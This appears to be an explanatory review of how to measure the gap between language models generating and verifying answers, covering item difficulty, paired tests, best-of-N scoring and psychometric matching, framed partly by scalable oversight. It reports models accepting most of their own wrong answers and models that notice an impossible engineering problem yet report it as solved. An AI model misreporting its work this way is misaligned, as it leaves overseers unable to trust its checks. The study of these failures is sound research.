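# Matching item difficulty when comparing generation and verification across domains

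## Solving, checking and what counts as the same item

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a language model judges answers and how well it produces them. Researchers measure it by testing the same model on generation, where it writes an answer to a question, and on verification, where it judges whether a given answer is correct or picks the correct one out of several. Many people expect verification to be easier, and many measurements support this. It is harder to determine how large the gap is, or whether it is larger in mathematics than in geography, for example, because the result depends on which questions and answers are in the test.

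The same question can be used for three tasks. "What is the capital of France?" requires generating an answer. "Is Paris the capital of France?" requires the verifier to judge a candidate answer, whoever wrote it. "Which of these is the capital of France: Lyon, Marseille, Nice or Paris?" requires choosing an answer. Each scored unit is an item, so a single question can yield one generation item plus another item for every candidate answer or list of options that an experimenter attaches to it.

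### Scoring the two tasks

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a researcher can ask a model the same question many times and measure its pass rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each question from each of 15 models, so a model that answered correctly 48 times would have a pass rate of 75% on that question. They measured a question's difficulty by its average pass rate across models, with a lower average meaning a harder question.

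Measuring verification takes two numbers, because a verifier can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Suppose it sees 100 candidate answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong. It accepts 76 of the correct ones, a true positive rate of 95%, and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, a true negative rate of 40%. Its plain accuracy is 84%, but a verifier that accepted every answer would score 80%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 67.5%, compared with 50% for accepting every answer.

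That 50% is the chance level, the score expected from guessing. It is 25% for a choice among four options and close to zero for an open question. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for chance by subtracting the score of the best constant guess. By this measure, if one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier has to exceed 90% plain accuracy to count as useful.

Real models fail in this lopsided way. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 grade-school word problems in late 2024, as open, true/false and multiple-choice questions. The false versions used a random number with as many digits as the right answer. The multiple-choice versions had five options, the last being "Something else". The table gives their results in percent, with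 balanced accuracy calculated from their two true/false scores.

| Model | Open question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Five options, "Something else" correct in a fifth of cases | Five options, "Something else" never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 86.2 | 69.7 | 83.7 |
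| Llama 8B | 75.3 | 73.7 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7 | 98.3 | 10.0 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 67.3 |
| Llama 1B | 48.0 | 47.7 | 37.0 | 42.3 | 11.7 | 10.7 |

Gemma accepted nearly every candidate answer. Testing it only on correct candidates would show a 40-point advantage for verification. On balanced accuracy, it scores slightly lower at checking than at solving, even though guessing scores 50% on checking and almost nothing on solving.

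### Why the comparison matters

One reason to compare generation and verification is oversight. People train and supervise models by judging their output, and some output is already too long or technical for a person to judge well. The problem of giving reliable feedback on such work is called scalable oversight. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed that models help by pointing out flaws in answers, which makes sense only if finding or confirming a flaw is easier than doing the original task. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) opens with the concern that people may lose the ability to check increasingly complex AI work efficiently.

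Companies already rely on the gap between solving and checking. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which by October 2025 was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. The same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, so both abilities should improve together. The review remains useful only if the model stays better at finding faults than at avoiding them.

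The other reason is self-improvement, since a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones can train on the good ones. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had small Qwen3 models answer questions without an answer key, filter their own answers through three kinds of check, and train on the answers that passed. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 percentage points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in coding on held-out tests. Training on unfiltered answers made it worse at coding, so the filter mattered there.

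The tests differ in difficulty, and the practice pool held about 53,000 questions in mathematics and 9,000 in coding, so those three gains can't be used to rank how well the model checks itself in each subject.

### Three meanings of "the same item"

A fair comparison seems to need the same items for both tasks. Researchers use "the same items" to describe three different arrangements, and each tests something different.

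In the loosest arrangement, only the question stays the same, and the experimenter can supply any candidate answer. The difficulty of checking then depends heavily on the candidate. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model can reject "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London". Generation is equally hard in both cases, but the measured gap between generation and verification would be larger with "Banana". Such a test measures how well a model rejects the wrong answers the experimenter chose, so two domains are comparable only if their wrong answers are about equally plausible.

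A stricter arrangement gives each question a fixed reference answer and a set of distractors (wrong options), so that every model judges the same text. But Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that adding options changes the task from generating a correct answer to separating it from the others, which may not require the question. They trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. This shows that the options alone contain clues to the answer, but it does not prove that other models use those clues when they can see the question.

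Chandak and colleagues also compared formats question by question, which is more informative than comparing averages. On hard mathematics problems, they had a model judge each answer option separately and counted it as right only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one. It scored about 50% this way and about 52% when it wrote its own answers. Although the averages were close, the two sets of results agreed only modestly on which questions the model got right, with a score of 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

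*ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult patient cases, shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Seven models faced six cases in two formats, with the patient, image and clinical question unchanged. Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, 16 differed between formats. Ten were passes only in free response, and six were passes only in multiple choice. The sample is small, and one cervical spine case supplied six of the ten, but the results are enough to rule out assuming that format has no effect.

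Small changes to the answer options can also reverse the sign of a gap. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, all five models did worse on multiple choice than on open questions when "Something else" was sometimes the right option. When "Something else" was never right, three of the five did better on multiple choice.

The format also affects some models more than others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a test of six models on 150 news questions, first with five answer options and then with none. Removing the options lowered accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22% for GPT-4o-mini. Guessing could explain some of that difference. With five options, a model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest gains 6 percentage points, while one that knows half gains 10.

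Requiring shared questions can also change the mix of subjects, which is a problem when comparing domains. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is true?"). When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a unique answer, they lost more than half, and the remainder leaned towards science and engineering.

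In the third arrangement, the model checks its own answers. This is the closest match to self-improvement and to a model reviewing its own code. It is also where verification tends to look weakest, because whatever led the model to a wrong answer can lead it to approve that answer. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The researchers then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without showing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each error was in general, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had written it. When a model solved the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated or matched the error 79% of the time.

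In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. (In the 100-candidate example above, 76 of the 88 accepted answers are correct, so the gain is 86.4% minus 80%, or 6.4 points.) Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and potentially largest when they checked answers from a different family of models. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that their reviewer caught a smaller share of known bugs in code written by the same model than in code written by people.

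*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, seems to point the other way, but only weakly. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A verifier that approves every step would agree with the human graders on all the correct steps and no others, so its score would equal the share of correct steps even though it checked nothing. A higher score shows some ability to check, though not how much, and is little evidence that checking is easier than solving.

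When a model checks its own answers, the test changes with the model. A strong model produces few wrong answers to catch, and those may be subtle. A question with a pass rate of 100% has no wrong answers to reject, and one with a pass rate of 0% has no correct answers to accept. Measuring both acceptance of correct answers and rejection of wrong ones therefore requires a mixed item, a question on which the model's sampled answers include both kinds. Zhou and colleagues aimed for four correct and four wrong answers per question from each model, but had to settle for less balanced sets on the easiest and hardest questions.

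Which candidate answers a model should check depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a model can filter its own output, researchers should test it on that output. They have more reason to fix the candidates in advance when comparing models or subjects.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Even with the items settled, gaps in different domains may have different causes. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

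A factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition, as when a person can't produce a name but knows it on sight. Recognition requires little more than a yes or no from a model, while recall requires the whole answer. A computational gap comes from the structure of the problem. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example, because solving one means trying many possibilities, while checking a finished grid is trivial. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising quality and being able to produce it, as when readers can tell that Shakespeare is good but can't write as well. Davidson and colleagues note that models, too, can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it.

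These kinds differ in what makes an item hard, and so in how hard the typical test is. The difficulty of recalling a fact depends a lot on how often it appeared in the training data. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, models did far better on widely reported share prices than on lottery numbers. For computation, difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and experimenters often set it themselves. Saunders and colleagues adjusted features such as the number of digits in an addition until the task was hard but possible for most of their models. Aesthetic work has no answer key, and when Saunders and colleagues had people compare summaries, the raters agreed only about 75% of the time. Labels that noisy limit the score even an excellent judge could get.

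The gap between solving and checking may therefore differ across domains because the items differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 50% on a mathematics test and a balanced accuracy of 80% when checking the answers, while on a geography test the figures are 95% and 97%. The gap is 30 points in mathematics and 2 in geography, but the geography pass rate left only 5 points of headroom (the distance between a score and the best possible score). If the geography items covered the capitals of medieval duchies instead of large countries, the geography gap might well be the larger of the two.

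The same doubt applies to published comparisons. Jin and colleagues found that models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical image questions than on general ones. Medical answers may be unusually hard to check, or the medical questions may have been harder for those models. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains in mathematics and logic than in tasks that rely on knowledge. Part of that difference is probably real, since a completed Sudoku grid can be checked without solving the puzzle, while an obscure fact offers no similar shortcut. It is unclear how much of the difference would remain if the tasks were matched on difficulty.

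### Four views and three disputes

There are four main ways to make the comparison fair. Saunders and colleagues do this most directly, using the same questions for both tasks and reporting both results in one score. A second approach is to give both tests to a reference group of people or models and compare each new result with that group's. Zhou and colleagues sort questions into bands of similar measured difficulty and look at verification within each band. The most ambitious approach is item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain each response by the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. It could in principle put solving and checking on one scale.

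Much of the disagreement is about whether a question that is hard to solve is also hard to check. If it isn't, grouping questions into bands by pass rate does not hold the difficulty of checking constant. Researchers also disagree about how much of a measured gap comes from ceiling and floor effects, where scores are so near the top or bottom of their range that real differences in ability barely show. A third dispute is whether gaps from different domains can be ranked at all, since the domains share neither questions nor candidate answers.

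## The view that shared questions and a shared score are enough

The most direct way to stop difficulty from distorting the comparison is to use the same questions for generation and verification. If a model answers 500 questions and then checks answers to the same 500, neither task gets an easier set. A researcher who tested solving on competition mathematics and checking on school arithmetic would find a gap even if the model were equally good at solving and checking.

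Pairing is attractive because it removes the effect of difficulty without anyone having to measure it. Suppose a hard question lowers a model's chance of success by 30 points on both tasks. Subtracting one result from the other for that question cancels the 30 points. The same happens with an easier question that lowers the chance by only 5 points on both. Researchers don't have to rate the questions, recruit people to take the test or fit a statistical model of ability, and each of those steps could introduce errors.

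Pairing also makes the result more precise. Scores vary from question to question, and if both scores tend to rise and fall together, that shared variation cancels in the difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculated that, across 40 pairs of models that had answered the same leaderboard questions, a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the usual formula for separate samples requires. The same arithmetic applies to one model doing two tasks.

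Comparing generation and verification on the same questions also requires a common unit for the two results. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the right scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy in verification was therefore 84%, which is 34 points above its generation accuracy. But chance is about 0% for generation and 50% for verification, so generation is about 16 points ahead when both are measured from chance.

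### One unit for both tasks

Saunders and colleagues scored both generation and verification by the quality of the answer the model ends up with. For generation, they took the average quality of a single sampled answer. For verification, they used best-of-N selection. They sampled N answers, had the model rate each one, and measured the quality of the one it rated highest. The gap is the verification score minus the generation score.

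Saunders and colleagues based the ratings on the model's judgement of whether an answer contained a flaw. Each rating was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No", so they could rank two answers even when the verdict on both was the same. Their main results used N = 2.

Suppose a model writes two answers to each of 100 questions. Both are correct on 40 questions, both are wrong on 30, and only one is correct on the other 30. An answer chosen at random is correct 55% of the time (the 40, plus half of the mixed 30). If the model picks the correct answer in 24 of the 30 mixed pairs, it scores 64%, which is 9 points better than choosing at random. A perfect verifier would score 70%. Selection helps only when the candidates differ in quality, as *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) also notes, so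 the possible gain depends on the pass rate.

A verifier that picked at random would score 55%, the same as generation, so a gap of zero means that the model picks no better than chance. A positive gap shows that the model has some skill at telling its good answers from its bad ones, which is a much weaker claim than saying that checking is easier than solving.

Saunders and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring this measure to plain accuracy on yes/no judgements. The first is that it doesn't require calibrating the verifier to each model's mix of good and bad answers. Fewer than 15% of the summaries from their weakest models had no flaws that human labellers could find, compared with more than 30% from their strongest. A verifier calibrated to a single share of flawed answers will accept too many answers from one model or reject too many from another, which makes it less accurate even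 if it ranks the answers perfectly. The second reason is that best-of-N uses only the ranking.

Their other reason is that a model can raise its accuracy just by sensing which questions are hard. On a test that mixes two-digit and ten-digit additions, a model could do well by accepting every answer to the short ones and rejecting every answer to the long ones, without looking at the answers. In best-of-N, the competing answers belong to the same question, so a general sense of its difficulty doesn't help the model choose between them.

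The study used five language models of differing capability. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned each one on answering, judging and critiquing together, so that whatever it knew in one role should be available in the others. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, with people judging the results. There were also synthetic tasks that a program could grade:

- adding two six-digit numbers
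- finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula
- putting a list of words in alphabetical order
- answering several questions about a text.

Even in this study, the researchers roughly matched difficulty by hand, tuning these tasks to be "difficult but possible for most models", rather than relying on pairing alone. The tuning did not work for every model. Some got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so the researchers sometimes had to repeat questions to build training sets in which half the answers were wrong.

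They found positive gaps consistently, "except when models are completely unable to do the task" and so have no correct answer to pick. They also tried choosing answers by the severity of the model's written critiques instead of by its own ratings. This worked less well for summaries and logical formulas, but better for addition and reading comprehension. They concluded that such gaps depend on the task.

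The summary results rest on human grading, which was unreliable. In a related experiment, labellers found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries when working alone and in 78% when they had model-written critiques to help them. A shared score puts both tasks in the same unit, but it can't correct for graders missing many of the flaws.

### Picking among a model's own answers

Two years later, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, used a very similar measure on a wider set of models and came to a gloomier conclusion. For each question, a model first wrote several answers (the published prompts show four). It then saw the list and chose the best. In simplified notation, with m questions:

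G = (1/m) Σ f(rᵢ, yᵢ)

D = (1/m) Σ f(cᵢ, yᵢ)

DG-DIFF = D − G

Here rᵢ is a randomly chosen candidate for question i, cᵢ is the candidate the model chose, yᵢ is the reference answer and f is the dataset's usual scoring rule. G is the generation score and D is the score for picking, which the paper calls discrimination.

Both scores are based on the same candidates, so on every question neither can be higher than the best candidate's score or lower than the worst candidate's. In an earlier experiment by West and colleagues, by contrast, models had to find a reference answer among distractors. A reference answer may be better than anything the model would write, whereas a model trying to improve itself can choose only from its own attempts.

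Jiang and colleagues ran 14 models on four datasets: 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 17,944 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 160 instruction-following tasks (MT-Bench), where GPT-4 graded the answers out of ten. The table shows selected results, with the generation score in percent before the arrow and the picking score after it.

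| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |

Their null hypothesis, the claim being tested, was that picking is no better than generating. They report that 54 of 56 tests failed to reject it. They did not run GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench, because GPT-4 was the grader there, so the count should be 53 of 55. The two exceptions were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both on TriviaQA.

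The largest change in the table is LLaMA-2 7B's fall on TriviaQA from 37.1% to 20.2%. Part of it comes from how Jiang and colleagues treated invalid replies. When a model failed to name one of the options, as this one did on 25.8% of the trivia questions, they gave it the score of its worst candidate. If those questions were of ordinary difficulty for the model, this rule accounts for at most about 10 of the 17 points. The rest seems to come from the model leaning towards wrong answers. Always choosing the first option wouldn't explain it, because the candidates come in random order and that habit would do as well as a random choice.

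When Jiang and colleagues had the model copy out its chosen answer instead of giving a number, it scored 29.3%, with 28.0% of replies invalid. The scoring rule could account for all of that smaller drop. The original figure therefore partly measures how well a small model followed the reply instructions.

The researchers also tried to improve the weaker results. Neither rewording the prompt nor adding examples of reasoning made much difference. Doubling or tripling the number of worked examples tended to help, but the gap remained small or negative. Two models trained to fill in missing text instead of predicting the next word did better. Flan-T5 XXL went from 28.7% to 34.5% on TriviaQA, and Flan-UL2 from 52.7% to 56.9%. Their training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

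The two studies' results differ but do not necessarily conflict, because their models were prepared differently. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to judge answers and found positive gaps almost everywhere. Jiang and colleagues mostly prompted general-purpose models with a few examples. Only about half of their gaps were positive, and only two of those were large enough to reject the null hypothesis. The older study shows that training can produce a useful verifier, and the newer one found little sign of one in most models without such training, though both sets of models are now long out of date.

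### What a paired test can detect

For the three datasets with right-or-wrong scores, Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It compares two yes/no results on the same items. Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, and for each one the researcher notes whether a randomly chosen answer was correct and whether the model's pick was correct:

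| | Pick correct | Pick wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer correct | 50 | 7 |
| Random answer wrong | 13 | 30 |

The generation score is 57% and the picking score is 63%, a gap of 6 points. The two results agree on 80 of the questions, which therefore don't favour either task. On the other 20, picking alone was correct 13 times and generation alone 7 times. If there were no real gap, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either task, like a coin toss. The chance of 13 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 13%. This p-value is above the customary 5%, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

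Adding 1,000 easy questions that the model gets right on both tasks would shrink the gap from 6 points to about half a point but leave the p-value at 13%. Items on which the tasks agree affect the size of the gap but give no evidence about its direction. A large benchmark can therefore provide very little evidence if a model gets almost the same items right on both tasks.

Failing to reject "no gap" also doesn't show that there is none. In the example, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +15 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage for picking to a large advantage. If the researcher had four times as many questions and every cell of the table grew fourfold, the score would be 52 wins to 28. The gap would still be 6 points, but the p-value would fall to about 0.5%.

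Kotawala gives a formula for how many questions a paired test needs. With the usual settings (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), the number is about 7.85 times the variance of the paired differences, divided by the square of the gap. With disagreement on a fifth of the questions, detecting a 6-point gap takes about 430 questions, and detecting a 1-point gap takes nearly 16,000.

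One of Kotawala's examples shows that the 5% significance threshold means little by itself. Two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 shared questions. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054. The difference is therefore significant under one version but not the other, and either way the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

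By the same arithmetic, if the two results disagreed on a fifth of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, a gap would have to be at least a little over 3 points to be detected reliably. No model in Jiang and colleagues' main experiment gained more than 2.2 points on GSM8K. Those tests could rule out a large advantage for picking, but they were unlikely to detect a small one.

The TriviaQA tests have a different problem, because the printed p-values don't fit the stated number of questions. LLaMA-2 13B gained 1.4 points, or about 250 of 17,944 questions. Even if the two results had disagreed on every question, which would make the evidence weakest, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.03, but Jiang and colleagues print 0.07. They may have run the test on a smaller sample. On the full set, at least this one more comparison would have counted against their hypothesis.

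Some rejections may also be flukes, since 55 tests at the 5% level can produce two or three by chance. The result for LLaMA-2 70B probably isn't a fluke, because its p-value rounds to zero. The study supports the claim that any advantage these models had in picking among their own answers was usually small, but it does not show that they had none.

### Paired designs on recent models

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) later applied the same idea to much stronger models, testing video understanding on 1,837 six-option questions from the Video-Holmes benchmark. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, answered each question eight times, and its individual answers were correct 55.6% of the time. When it saw all eight of its answers and picked one, it scored 58.95%.

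By the measure that Saunders and colleagues used, that is a gap of more than 3 points in favour of verification. But taking the most common of the eight answers scored 58.90% without any checking. On another video benchmark, Qwen's pick matched the most common answer 95.1% of the time. With more than two candidates, a model can beat the average sample by following the majority, so the average is too easy a baseline. Using two candidates, as Saunders and colleagues did, avoids this problem because two different answers have no majority.

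The study also compared picking with a fresh attempt at the question. It defines the selection increment as a model's accuracy when it is given the candidate answers minus its accuracy when it isn't. For Qwen, the increment was 28.7 points, because the model scored only 27.7% on the fresh attempt, though it had averaged 55.6% when producing the candidates. A limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) on its replies had reduced its accuracy far more in solving than in picking. With a higher limit, the increment fell. Sharing questions doesn't make a comparison fair if the token limit is too low for one of the tasks.

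Results for a weaker model, Phi-3.5-Vision, show how much the baseline matters. Phi scored 32.5% by itself and 51.8% when choosing among Qwen's answers, a gain of 19.3 points. But an answer picked at random from Qwen's list would have been correct 55.6% of the time, so Phi's choices were 3.8 points worse than chance. Phi scored higher with the list because Qwen was the better solver.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest verifier on this benchmark, reached 62.0%, 3.1 points above the majority vote. Some of its correct choices were not on the list of candidate answers, so it had solved those questions itself. Counting only choices from the list cut its lead to 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even when the questions and scoring are the same, a fair measure has to separate picking a correct answer from solving the question.

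The name of the measure can also mislead. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses "generation-verification gap" for the share of questions with at least one correct sample minus the share on which the verifier picks a correct sample. Under this definition, a large gap means that verification is failing, which is the reverse of the usual meaning. At least one of Qwen's eight answers was correct on 78.8% of the Video-Holmes questions, so GPT-5.6 Sol would have a gap of 16.8 points.

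Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they often check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models that checked while solving also gained least from a separate round of checking their own answers. Counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking, but the pattern makes sense. If checking has already raised the generation score, a model that checks well may show only a small gap between generation and verification.

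A tighter form of pairing changes a single detail of the question. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) pairs each engineering problem with a version in which one number or premise makes the task impossible. Fourteen models received prompts to solve the problems, critique them and check their premises. Some comparisons between models used only problem pairs in which both models had solved the sound version. This rules out one common explanation for missing the flaw, that the problem was already too hard.

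This design also exposed failures that a single score would hide. Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that reveals the flaw but still reached the wrong conclusion on 14 of 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the problems it got wrong, but in five of those eight it went on to give numbers for a situation that can't exist. A grader looking only at the final answer would record these as failures to verify, although the models had done much of the checking correctly.

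### Same questions, different candidates

The best evidence that shared questions are not enough comes from another experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who made the wrong candidates easier to spot but kept the questions, the correct candidates and the scoring the same. On TriviaQA, they replaced each wrong answer with the correct answer to a different question, so a question about a person might have a city among its options. On GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100.

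Picking now beat generation by a wide margin on TriviaQA, and the gap also improved for every model tested on GSM8K. The number of correct candidates was the same, so the generation score could not have changed. The whole change in the gap came from how plausible the wrong answers were.

In an ordinary paired test, the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes, so the experimenter doesn't control how plausible they are. Their plausibility may well differ between domains. A wrong date looks much like the right one, while a slip in a calculation can leave a contradiction that a careful reader would catch. Plausibility also depends on which model made the mistake, since Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own errors more readily than those of other models. Pairing can cancel a question's difficulty only to the extent that it affects solving and checking alike, and it doesn't remove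 the effect of how hard the candidate answers are to judge.

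## The view that both tasks must first be calibrated on a reference group

Researchers can find out whether a high checking score reflects skill or easily spotted wrong answers by giving the same test to a reference group. If a group of people averages 95% at checking and 50% at solving, a 45-point gap is not unusual for a model with similar scores. On this view, researchers can't interpret a model's gap until a reference group has taken both tests.

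### How a general weakness can look like a specific one

Psychologists worked on this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Loren and Jean Chapman studied disordered thought in schizophrenia and, like most researchers in the field, looked for differential deficits, meaning kinds of task on which patients did especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that the field's many contradictory findings had puzzled them, and that they came to suspect some of those findings, including their own, reflected a general deficit. Patients tend to score below healthy people on almost every task, so a researcher who compares two tasks is comparing two deficits whose sizes depend partly on the tests.

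Suppose patients are equally impaired at remembering words and faces, so that on every item their odds of success are a third of a healthy person's. On a hard word test, healthy people average 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1, so the patients' odds are 1 to 3 and they score 25%. On an easy face test, healthy people average 95%, or 19 to 1, so the patients' odds are 19 to 3 and they score 86%. The deficit is 25 points for words and 9 for faces. A researcher could easily misreport this difference as a special problem with verbal memory.

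The word test exaggerates the difference because its items are of middling difficulty, which usually spreads people's scores out the most. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than luck, also matters. The Chapmans found that a group with a general deficit falls furthest behind on the tests with the greatest variance and reliability.

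In 1978 the Chapmans suggested using true score variance, which is a test's reliability multiplied by the variance of its scores, to measure how well the test can register real differences between people, or its discriminating power. For example, a vocabulary test with a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.8 has a true score variance of 180, while a puzzle test with a standard deviation of 8 points and a reliability of 0.5 has a true score variance of 32. Someone whose real ability is one standard deviation below average on both would be about 13 points behind on vocabulary and 6 on puzzles.

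In *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit* (1973), Chapman and Chapman estimated that artefacts of this kind obscured the results of most of the several dozen studies of differential deficit published each year.

### Matching the tests

Their remedy was to match the two tests on healthy people only, before comparing the groups. The tests should have the same reliability, the same shape of score distribution, and the same average, spread and distribution of item difficulty. If patients were included in the matching, a real deficit on one task would make that task look harder, and the researcher would swap in easier items until the deficit no longer showed.

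In the memory example, the researcher would replace the easy faces with harder ones until healthy people averaged 50% on both tests. Patients would then score 25% on both, and the apparent problem with words would disappear. If they scored 15% on faces instead, that would be evidence of a real problem with faces.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose people average 60% at solving and 90% at checking, while the model scores 43% and 82%. The raw gap is 39 points in favour of checking. A researcher might try to correct for the easier test by subtracting the human scores:

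relative gap = (model's checking − people's checking) − (model's solving − people's solving)

The result is −8 − (−17), so the model still seems 9 points better at checking than its solving would suggest, even though its odds of success are half those of people on every item of both kinds. This is the artefact the Chapmans described. If the checking items were harder, so that people also averaged 60% on them, the model would score 43% on both tests and both versions of the gap would be zero. The tests therefore have to be matched, in addition to collecting human scores. Comparing two domains takes four matched tests, one for solving and one for checking in each.

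Matching the tests on average score alone would be a mistake, because guessing helps more on yes/no items than on open questions. A score of 60% could mean knowing only a fifth of the answers on a yes/no test, but about 60% of them on a test with open questions. Guessing also makes scores less reliable, so a researcher would probably need many more yes/no items than open questions to match the tests fully.

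### Replies to the Chapmans

Later researchers have often measured discriminating power without building matched tests. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* (Lesh, Westphal and colleagues, 2013) compared 43 patients in their first episode of schizophrenia with 54 healthy people on two tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a colour word, which is hard when the word names a different colour. In the AX task, they press one button for the letter X if it follows an A, and another button otherwise.

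Patients showed a larger deficit on the AX task than on the Stroop task. To check whether this difference came from the tests themselves, Lesh and colleagues calculated true score variance in the healthy group. The two tasks were close overall, at 64.3 for AX and 70.0 for Stroop. On the most demanding trials, where an X followed the wrong letter or the ink color clashed with the word, the variance was 2.7 for AX and 15.8 for Stroop. Because patients showed the larger deficit on the task with less discriminating power on those trials, the researchers argued that measurement alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

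This argument assumes that a test distinguishes among patients about as well as it does among healthy people. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* reports data on the same AX task that cast doubt on this. Reliability was significantly lower among healthy people than among patients on two of the four trial types, and the difference was in the same direction on the other two. The likely cause was how much scores varied within each group. If healthy people rarely make mistakes on a type of trial, their scores will hardly differ, even if the same trials distinguish well among patients. The low figure of 2.7 may therefore reflect the reference group as much as the task.

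Researchers can also declare a match too quickly. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* compares verbal and spatial memory tasks, whose discriminating power was 33.4 and 49.3. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper treats the tasks as equally sensitive. But the spatial figure is almost 50% higher, and the reported test implies a p-value of about 0.07. With such a small sample, the test could miss a large difference in sensitivity.

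A more basic problem is that true score variance may be a poor measure of discriminating power. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) simulated free-response and forced-choice tests, which correspond to writing an answer and picking one, with many combinations of difficulty, reliability, variance and length. Because the researchers had set the simulated groups' abilities, they could calculate an ideal index of discriminating power. True score variance explained only about 10% of the variation in that index.

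The Chapmans' account of the problem has held up better than this solution to it. Strauss (2001), in *Demonstrating specific cognitive deficits*, repeated their warning that a larger deficit on one task is ambiguous unless the tasks have comparable discriminating power.

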